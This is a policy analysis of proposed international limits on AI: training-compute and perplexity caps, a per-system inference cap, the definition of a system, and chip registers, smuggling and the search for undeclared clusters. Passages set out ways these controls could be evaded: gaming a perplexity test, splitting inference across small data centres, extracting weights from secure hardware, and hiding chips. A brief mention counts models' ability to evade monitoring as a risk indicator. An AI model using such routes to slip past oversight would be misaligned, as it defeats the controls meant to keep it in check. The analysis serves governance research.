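Compute is still a good guide to ability among models built at the same time by developers with similar methods, as Mertens and colleagues found at the frontier. It is a poor guide across several years, and a treaty has to last that long. Hooker suggested thresholds that adjust as models change, together with other measures of risk. An adjustable threshold works well for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, since regulators can always examine the most advanced models of the day. But a cap that rose with the field would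 prevent nothing, so governments would have to lower it, against the interests of every developer near the limit.

### Capping perplexity instead

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed setting these limits by perplexity, a closer measure of ability than compute. The measure came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), who had recommended it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a way to compare developers and set shared safety standards.

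Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has never seen, and lower scores are better. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as somebody choosing between two equally likely tokens.

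OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5's loss on this code was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to resolve open problems in mathematics when their loss reached about 0.76, which is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that companies agree not to go below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specified milestone.

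A limit on loss has an advantage over a compute cap. If somebody finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the limit still applies, and nobody has to estimate k or revise the number. Developers can also forecast a model's loss from smaller runs, so they would have some warning before they exceeded the limit.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of a shared measure and published Anthropic's loss figures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss, which a Japanese news report summarises (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). Loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the number by changing how they arrange training or format the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan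 thinks may be more dangerous.

His evidence for the first drawback is strong. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The reasoning model o3 scores 149 with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three, with a loss of about 0.876, yet it scores 137, below o1 and o3. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's curve shows little change in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more useful.

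Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he measured how well the underlying pre-trained models predicted recent text and code (their perplexity). He then fitted a line that predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models as a group, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent.

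If this carries over to the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, and companies that could no longer improve pre-training would put more effort into everything else. Larsen and colleagues think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with post-training alone.

They also show how a developer could cheat. A model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they might miss a subtler one, such as training on data that makes the model slightly worse at the official test. Auditors would need access to the training methods and data, which companies guard closely. The Rupture Brief observes that OpenAI's essays do not mention outside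 checks, while Kaplan suggests that evaluators could work inside the companies.

A compute cap can cover all stages of training, including reinforcement learning, but doesn't account for better methods, while a perplexity limit accounts for better methods in pre-training but doesn't cover anything afterwards. Governments could use both, and Larsen and colleagues would include a perplexity limit among several measures. Kaplan would also combine several indicators, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also wants to track how much of the work of developing new models AI now does.

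Those additions require judgements about ability, which a compute cap was supposed to avoid. Companies that share their test results might be able to work with such judgements, but rival governments would find them much harder to check than a count of chips.

Governments can't use either measure to determine where to set the limit. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of training compute, either.

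### Which cap levels could work

Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP does not keep AI below autonomous general ability. GPT-6 Astra is probably just within it, and several highly capable Claude models used a tenth as much compute or less. The cap may still delay superintelligence, his main aim for it, but there is no good estimate of how much compute superintelligence would take. Epoch AI projected from past trends that developers would have trained about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. A cap of 10^27 would leave developers free to improve all of those models that fall below it.

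A training cap of 10^26 FLOP would stop new models the size of GPT-6 Astra but, if Nesov's guess is right, not new models like Opus 4.6. It would restrain Fable 5.0's successors only briefly. Nesov estimates that a developer using the methods of late 2026 could match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 FLOP.

Whether a training cap of 10^25 FLOP keeps AI below autonomous general ability depends on k, the factor by which the compute needed to train a model of given ability falls each year. If an agent like Opus 4.6 took 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2026, developers could build an equivalent with 10^25 after about two years if k is 3, or after about seven months if k is 60. The second date has already passed. The abilities of the best open-weight models suggest that models trained under this cap are at most slightly below autonomous general ability, and running them for longer could close some of that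 gap.

Of these caps, MIRI's 10^24 has the strongest case. On the same assumptions, it would keep an Opus-like agent out of reach until early 2030 if progress runs at a factor of 3, but only until early 2027 at a factor of 60. MIRI expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, so at the faster rate the cap would be obsolete before it took effect. At the slower rate, it would be useful to governments for only one or two years, or longer if restrictions on research succeeded or if progress really is slower for small models. No published evidence supports a fixed cap at any of these levels as a lasting barrier.

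Even the lowest cap would apply only to new training. By the end of 2026, companies already had the agents that a cap was meant to prevent, and limiting what those agents do would require controls on inference.

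## What a cap on inference limits

Aguirre would limit every AI system to 10^20 FLOP/s at inference, to stop AI from "operating too quickly". The limit covers the combined speed of all the copies of a model that work together, so a company could run many ordinary copies or fewer fast ones. But 10^20 FLOP/s is enough to do either on a very large scale, and the limit would not stop anyone from running autonomous general AI.

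### What 10^20 FLOP/s can run

At two operations per parameter, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to write one, so a system at the cap could write:

10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^8 tokens per second

If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, roughly ten times as fast as most people read, the cap allows ten million copies.

The number of copies a cap allows depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how AI agents use large token budgets, includes an open-weight model that has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion per token. The cap would allow about 59 million copies of that model, but only a million copies of one that used a trillion parameters per token. These figures assume that chips are never idle while data loads. If regulators measured the cap by the hardware's top speed,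 and the chips ran at a tenth of that speed, each figure would be a tenth as large.

No single copy could use the whole allowance. A model has to finish each token before it starts the next, and it has to read its parameters from memory each time, which limits its speed long before the inference cap does. Even a copy that wrote 5,000 tokens a second, a hundred times the rate assumed above, would use only 10^15 FLOP/s, and the cap would allow 100,000 such copies. Aguirre's minimum version of superintelligence, a great many AGIs running at 100 times human speed, would therefore fit under the inference cap. The training cap would have to prevent it by keeping each copy below the level of the best human experts.

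In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) cites a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a leading model could later run "millions" of copies of it. Amodei also estimates that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. The cap would permit roughly what he describes, but it would be much tighter for models that compute for a long time before answering. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 needed the full 10^20 FLOP/s allowed by the cap to solve hard puzzles as quickly as people do.

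The cap applies to each system separately, so it doesn't limit how much AI the world runs in total. Epoch AI, counting chip sales, put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for 150 systems at the cap. That count includes chips used for training, so it is an upper bound on inference capacity at the time.

### Comparing the cap with a brain

The cap can also be compared with estimates of how much computation the brain does. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Brain cells send electrical pulses, or spikes, to each other through junctions called synapses. Carlsmith estimates that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes pass through synapses each second, and that a computer would need 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each one. Multiplying the two gives 10^13 to 10^17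 FLOP/s, with a midpoint of 10^15 on a logarithmic scale.

At the midpoint, one H100 does as much computation as one brain. The table applies the same conversions to other limits that Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* have suggested.

| Limit (FLOP/s) | H100 chips at full speed | Copies writing 50 tokens a second | Brains at 10^15 FLOP/s (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16, Aguirre's 2024 example | 10 | 1,000 | 10 (0.1 to 1,000) |
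| 10^19, *A Narrow Path* | 10,000 | 1 million | 10,000 (100 to 1 million) |
| 10^20, Aguirre's present cap | 100,000 | 10 million | 100,000 (1,000 to 10 million) |

The present cap would rule out even one human-level AI running at human speed only if that AI needed 1,000 times as much computation as the highest brain estimate. Having enough computation doesn't mean anyone knows how to turn it into thought. But companies already run agents that can do many hours of skilled work by themselves, and each copy probably uses a tiny fraction of 10^20 FLOP/s. The inference cap therefore limits how many such agents can work together and how fast they can work, but it does not prevent AGI.

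Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks human-level AI might eventually need very little hardware. He gives a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card in 2023, could run at human speed an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that people have had about three years to make such an AI efficient after learning how to build it.

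Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper limit on what is necessary. He prefers the low end of Carlsmith's figures, 10^13 to 10^14 spikes a second at 1 FLOP each. He expects large savings from software that uses the brain's methods without simulating its cells, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. He suggests a saving of perhaps 100-fold, though he admits he has no justification for that number. He concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound, and the RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10^13. He also estimates that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes, which the card could read 100 times a second.

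Jacob Cannell, who has written about brains and AI hardware, objected that the card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers. Most possible connections between brain cells don't exist, so a dense table of them would be mostly zeros. Cannell estimated the real requirement at about 10^17 FLOP/s and thought one brain-sized model would need about 100 cards just to read its memory fast enough. Byrnes replied that the brain doesn't seem to get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does, so he saw no reason to think it needs so many synapses to save computation.

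In 2024 Byrnes raised the upper limit of his memory estimate to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That is more than the card's 24 gigabytes, but he kept the same odds. His greatest doubt is that researchers may miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and use far more computation to compensate.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median estimate from 108 people was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for an AI that passed a less demanding test. According to Byrnes, only one forecaster, Aguirre, gave a specific argument for such a high number. Aguirre thought evolution had probably brought the brain within a couple of orders of magnitude of the minimum energy that physics requires for computation. Byrnes answered that nerve cells spend a lot of energy just moving signals from place to place.

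Nobody has the algorithm that Byrnes imagines, so his 75 per cent is a personal guess. But the cap would leave enough compute for human-level AI even if the higher estimates are right, because 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s is only a three-hundredth of the cap. The disagreement matters more for enforcement. If Byrnes is right, a cap that prevented human-level AI would have to be about a million times lower, and governments would have to monitor household computers.

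### What counts as one system

Aguirre applies the limit to an AI system "of connected neural networks and other software". This wording doesn't specify how closely the parts must be connected, and his appendix offers two ways to decide. His formal definition of the inference rate counts only the computation that could have affected an output. But for a single network running steadily, he approximates the rate by the speed of the whole cluster, which may be serving millions of unrelated users.

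| Case | Counting by effect on the output | Counting by cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that share no memory | Separate systems | One system if they share a cluster |
| Agents that exchange messages | One system | One system only if they share a cluster |
| One company's whole fleet | Separate, except where agents interact | One system per cluster |
| Two firms using the same weights | Separate unless their agents interact | Separate unless they rent the same cluster |

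Suppose a company runs copies of a model on 200,000 H100s at full speed to answer questions from the public. The copies share no memory, and no user's conversation affects anyone else's. If the cap applies to each cluster, the company is at twice the limit, but it could comply by dividing the chips between two buildings, which would make nobody safer. If the cap applies only to the compute that affects a given output, each conversation counts as a tiny system, and the company could expand its service indefinitely.

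Counting by effect better captures what Aguirre wants to prevent, such as a huge team of AI agents doing research together. Those agents might share a library of code, and each might depend on thousands of others' results, so their computation would be counted together. But so would the computation of agents that only read each other's posts on a public website. Because Aguirre stops counting where a person has significantly changed the input, a company could have employees edit the messages between groups of agents, and an inspector would have to judge whether the edits were significant.

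Two firms that download the same open weights would each have an allowance of 10^20 FLOP/s, as would any subsidiary that operated independently. If the firms' agents began negotiating with each other, those agents might become one system without either firm knowing how much computation the other was using.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, has a definition that is easier to check, though it serves a different purpose. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to perform work together. Inspectors can measure bandwidth, and training normally needs a lot of it, but agents that communicate in text need very little. At 32 bits per token, ten million agents each writing 50 tokens a second would produce 16 gigabits a second. A system at Aguirre's cap could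 therefore exchange all its text over links below the bandwidth limit. The rule about performing work together would still cover it, but to apply that rule, inspectors would have to find out what the agents were doing.

Any of these definitions would probably cover a single project in one very large data centre. For agents spread across several sites or companies, inspectors would have to judge whose operations to add together.

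### How more inference makes a model more capable

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on earlier steps or correct them. Developers use reinforcement learning to encourage this behavior. Users can also run a model many times and choose the best result, or let an agent act, see what happened and try something else. All these ways of running a model use more inference compute without changing its weights.

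Ord gives a rule of thumb for comparing this with training. Earlier studies suggested that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. He takes a value within that range:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference performs like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Extra inference could make up nearly all of the difference between MIRI's training cap and Aguirre's. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes that a similar sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute is a better guide to ability than training compute alone.

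Such a rule can only be approximate, because the gains vary by task. Ord says the gains are greatest where somebody can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and on problems that take people a long time. In early 2025, he warned that many methods stopped improving results beyond a certain point, so a GPT-4-level model might not be able to use 100,000 times more inference effectively, but he noted that companies were quickly finding ways to raise that point.

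Tests since then have shown continued gains with very large token budgets. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, had seven models attempt simulated cyberattacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and the testers found no plateau. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps.

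In another set of cyber tests, the institute found that models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, success on software tasks rose by about 25 per cent when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

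*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested six leading models with inference budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual. It concluded that tests with a small fixed budget can miss abilities that appear only at larger budgets, and may miss more as models advance. A regulator who tested a model with a small budget could therefore approve it without seeing what a user with more compute could make it do.

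Extra inference can only help so much, especially on work that requires a new approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied an agent tasked with improving other models through further training. On a test of school mathematics, the agent achieved about 90 per cent of its improvement in the first half of its token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, more tokens helped it refine its original strategy but not find a better one. This is somewhat reassuring about runaway self-improvement, because an agent that cannot change a poor research strategy gains little from more time.

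### What this means for a cap on training alone

The largest budget in the cyberattack tests, 100 million tokens, would take very little compute compared with a training run. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need at most about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to process that many tokens, which one H100 could do in under six hours at full speed. MIRI would allow 50,000 times as much compute for training a model. Neither Aguirre's training cap nor MIRI's would count this inference compute toward the model's total.

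Existing laws have the same gap, since the training thresholds in European and American rules don't cover inference, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about whether they should. Ord explains that the change would be awkward because a training threshold identifies dangerous models, while a threshold that included inference would depend on how somebody used the model. The same model might be below the limit when it answered an email and above it when it spent a week on a proof. He suggests a lower training threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

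A limit on speed avoids part of this difficulty because nobody has to add up the computation behind each answer. It also makes companies choose between running more copies and having each copy think more. If every copy used 10,000 times as much computation to finish its work in the same time, a system at Aguirre's cap could run 1,000 copies instead of ten million. But a user willing to wait could give one agent 10,000 times as many tokens without running it faster.

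Companies can also turn inference back into training. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play the board game Go, used a network to guide a search through thousands of possible moves. The search made it a stronger player but took more computation. Developers then trained the network to predict the results of the search, so the next version played better without searching, and they repeated the process. Ord thinks a similar cycle for general AI might lead to explosive growth in ability.

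The inference cap would hardly slow that cycle. At 5 × 10^8 tokens a second, one system could generate 50 trillion tokens, enough to train a very large model, in about 28 hours. The training rules would have more effect, because Aguirre's count would include the computation used to generate the text, and MIRI's inspectors could refuse to approve the new training run.

### Why MIRI would leave inference free

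Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models. They think inspectors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than the use of an existing one for dangerous work. The same chips might be running a harmless assistant or helping to design a superintelligence, and an inspector would have to look at the content to know which. The draft does let its technical body limit chip speed, but only to help inspectors distinguish permitted from prohibited work.

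This plan depends on governments acting before anyone trains a dangerous model. Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a more harmful successor. Once a dangerous model exists, he argues, its owner cannot prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Developers routinely make many copies during training, on different chips and at different stages. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Someone might even recover a model from secure hardware by measuring physical signals such as power use. The developer would be in the best position to do this and might have a strong reason to.

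The model could then run on very little equipment. MIRI would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and a cluster that size has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. If the model used 100 billion parameters per token, the cluster could run up to 1,600 copies at full speed. Aguirre's inference cap wouldn't prevent this either, because it allows more than 6,000 times the cluster's computing speed.

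Under MIRI's approach, governments would not need to inspect everyday use of AI. Hospitals, companies and individuals could keep the AI they already had, which Barnett thinks would make restraint less costly and easier to accept politically. If dangerous models don't exist yet, governments have little reason to intrude on the use of safe ones.

But Scher and colleagues based their judgement on the models of August 2025, which they thought could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much. The strongest models of late 2026 are much closer to being able to cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI research. If any of them can do either, MIRI's reasoning no longer supports leaving inference unrestricted.

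### The case for limiting inference as well

An inference cap could still help after a dangerous model exists, when it is too late for a training cap. Anyone who stole the model or downloaded its released weights would still need a very large cluster to run millions of copies. Barnett notes that if a model is dangerous only when it uses a lot of inference, dangerous uses may be possible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. A cap would then limit the harm without requiring officials to understand every task the model performed.

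An inference cap could also give researchers more time. Ord points out that if the first human-level systems depend on heavy inference, they may be expensive to run and few in number, so researchers could study them before they transformed the economy. A strict cap would strengthen that effect. It might also slow a company that wanted to replace its researchers with millions of AI agents, though Aguirre's figure is too high to slow it much if the models use 100 billion parameters per token.

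A much lower limit would bring the privacy problem back. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests to a model affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs. A regulator could measure a cluster's total speed without reading any requests, but this measurement would not show which copies were working together. Ord notes that developers can divide inference between many sites without the fast connections that training needs, so somebody who wanted to avoid a limit could use several small data centres instead of one large one.

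Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference. For 15 of them, major providers already used the basic technology commercially, but most of that technology depends on the operator's cooperation. None was adequate against a capable government running the models itself. A second reviewer checked seven of Ansari's readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five, so the individual scores are uncertain.

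An inference cap therefore makes sense alongside a training cap if it is low enough to restrict large teams of agents and has a workable definition of a system. Aguirre's version meets neither condition. If a dangerous model already exists, Barnett would go further and require chips to run only approved models, or have monitors look for prohibited work such as designing biological weapons. Governments would then have to find and supervise even the small clusters that MIRI's draft leaves alone.

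## Counting chips and finding undeclared clusters

Every cap described so far depends on governments knowing where the AI chips are. Inspectors can only measure what happens in data centres they know about. They have a good chance of tracking new chips, because very few factories can make them. Chips that have already been sold are harder to find, and the difficulty grows quickly as clusters get smaller. A high cap is therefore easier to enforce than a low one, since only a very large cluster could exceed it in a reasonable time.

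### A supply chain with few makers

Nvidia designs most AI chips. A factory then makes the logic chip, the part that does the arithmetic, using lithography, which prints tiny patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet light, and ASML is the only company whose machines can produce and focus it. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

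The logic chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. A packaging plant then joins the memory and the logic chip into one unit. TSMC dominates that stage too, and Koopmanschap and Barten say no other company can match its scale or the proportion of its units that work.

Inspectors could therefore see nearly every new AI chip by watching a handful of sites. Scher and colleagues would start with the factories that make memory and logic chips, then follow the chips through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. The same companies also make phone chips, but inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers.

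A secret chip factory is unlikely to disrupt this arrangement soon. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. He also expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold.

China is a partial exception because it is building its own supply chain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. The site has a capacity equal to roughly 100,000 H100s, about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Memphis. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as to those in Taiwan and South Korea.

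Taiwan poses a diplomatic problem because TSMC is based there and China does not recognise Taiwan's government. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

### Following a chip from factory to scrap

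Chip accounting means keeping a verified record of how many AI chips exist, where they are and who holds them. MIRI's draft treaty has the most detailed scheme, and a batch of 1,000 new chips shows how it would work.

Inspectors would begin recording the batch while factories were still making its parts. They could compare the number of logic chips that left one plant with the number that reached the next, allowing for rejects. If inspectors could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips.

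The manufacturer could then sell the batch. Sales to buyers in member countries would normally be allowed, and other sales would normally be refused. The draft is stricter about chip-making machines. Even a member could buy them only if the United States and China both agreed, because a factory can make chips for many years after its owner leaves the treaty.

The seller's government would have to give at least 14 days' notice before the chips moved, whether within a country or across a border. The treaty's technical body would have to approve the move, and its inspectors could watch it. For an international shipment, both governments would agree with the technical body on the route, who would hold the chips along the way, and how the buyer would confirm that they arrived.

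Once in a data centre, the chips would go on a register listing their location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and the equipment that connects them. The type matters because chips differ widely in speed. Governments would submit their first registers within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update them at least every 90 days.

A broken chip would still count as a working one until inspectors had watched it being destroyed and the technical body had a certificate to prove it. Nobody could salvage parts without permission. Governments might also buy broken chips cheaply to stop anyone from repairing them for use elsewhere.

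If all this worked, the accounts would balance:

missing chips = chips made − (registered + in transit + destroyed + lawfully held in small lots)

The count would have to be very accurate. In a world stock of 20 million chips, an error of 1 per cent is 200,000 chips, which could perform 10^27 FLOP in about five months if they were all H100s in one place. The small lots add to the error, because the draft asks governments only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips. Scher and colleagues expect few of these chips to remain unaccounted for after governments have registered the clusters.

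Inspectors have done comparable work before. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could watch the gates of certain former missile plants for 13 years, and weigh or sometimes X-ray the vehicles that came out. Chips are harder to check this way because they lack a missile's large size and recognisable shape, and Scher and colleagues concede that the outside of a chip reveals little about what it can do.

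### Declared facilities and the 16-chip rule

MIRI's draft would require any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would be affected. Governments would have 120 days to find all clusters above this limit and bring them into declared facilities. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each facility within 12 hours from an international airport.

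Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and continue running existing AI models under supervision. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s would usually have to move into a shared building, and their owners would use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Governments could encourage owners to declare their chips by offering to buy them or to subsidise the owners' electricity.

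An appendix to the draft sets out a slower timetable. Inspectors would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters could take until the second year. The appendix contradicts the 120-day deadline in the treaty text but is probably more realistic.

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are still worth finding as factories add new ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much AI computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024, so today's stock will soon be a small share of the total. But a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips can train the same model whether the world has one million other chips or 100 million.

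They also reject a purely voluntary register. Some owners would refuse to take part, and even governments that registered everything would suspect each other of holding chips back.

### How much of the world's stock is accounted for

Nobody keeps such a register today, but outside researchers have made a rough count. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these (78 per cent) to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some unknown.

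The ownership figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because that is how their source, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, measures capacity. One fast new chip therefore counts as several. *AI Chip Owners* also estimates ownership from company accounts and market research instead of serial numbers. For example, Nvidia reported that its five largest customers provided slightly more than half of its data-centre revenue in one quarter, and Epoch AI used analysts' estimates to divide that share among them. For most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, the top of the uncertainty range is about twice the bottom.

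Governments could quickly improve on this because ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. American officials could learn about most of that capacity by requiring these five companies to hand over their records.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had found the buildings that house 15 per cent of the stock. That figure seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of a world total of roughly 15 million.

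The census has since improved a great deal. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's working AI capacity, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. The database by then listed 99 sites. The largest, Colossus 2, had computing capacity equivalent to 1.475 million H100s.

Epoch AI, a small research organisation, tripled its coverage in about a year using satellite images, building permits and company statements. Governments could also demand sales records and send inspectors, so they should be able to do better, at least on their own territory. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and on the United States, so the half it is missing is not necessarily hidden. It warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

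### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the best evidence of how easily chips get past existing controls. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers still brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000.

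That middle estimate is slightly more than the computing power Elon Musk's AI company was using at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts at 615,000 H100-equivalents. If all the smuggled chips were in one place, they could reach Aguirre's training cap of 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks.

Trade records support the view that smuggling is widespread. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that studies illicit trade, found from Chinese government records that universities and research institutes were among the likely buyers of restricted Nvidia chips.

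Smuggling also makes the ownership census less reliable. Epoch AI's figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, but each of those chips had a first buyer somewhere, so some of the capacity Epoch lists under other owners is probably in China.

These figures don't show that a treaty would fail in the same way. A Chinese company that buys a smuggled chip breaks American law, and the Chinese government has little reason to stop it. If China joined a treaty, its own police and customs officers would look for the same chips, and the government could offer an amnesty to owners who declared them. The figures are more worrying for an agreement that China did not join, or that it joined without meaning to comply.

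### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025 to tighten US export controls, would require exporters to check where advanced chips end up, using methods such as site inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips themselves. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill.

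Industry has disputed whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

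Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. Rehman, who has no legal training, notes that it calls for only "periodic" inspections and argues that they should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. The Commerce Department could also choose another method and require no inspections. The department would have up to a year to bring in the main requirement, three times as long as MIRI would give governments to register every large cluster.

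Even a stricter version would provide only part of what a cap needs. The main requirement applies to chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so it would not create a register of chips inside the United States, where most of the largest data centres are. The Chinese government therefore could not use it to check for secret American training runs.

### Finding undeclared clusters

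Koopmanschap and Barten ask how well each of the three parts of enforcement would work if governments had to lower the cap. They conclude that two would remain manageable. Inspectors can watch the chips in declared facilities one by one, and can cut the power if they are unsure what the chips are doing. Governments can also track new chips from the factory and, as a last resort, stop production.

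The remaining sub-problem is finding undeclared clusters, and the methods for doing this fail below a certain cluster size. If governments could reliably track new chips, they would have to solve this problem only once, for the chips that existed when the agreement began. A hidden stock would then become less useful as it aged, because its owner could not replace failed chips.

Satellite images work well for finding large sites. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation around a building. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs far more cooling than most buildings of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image-recognition program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed every one below that level, though the sample included only four.

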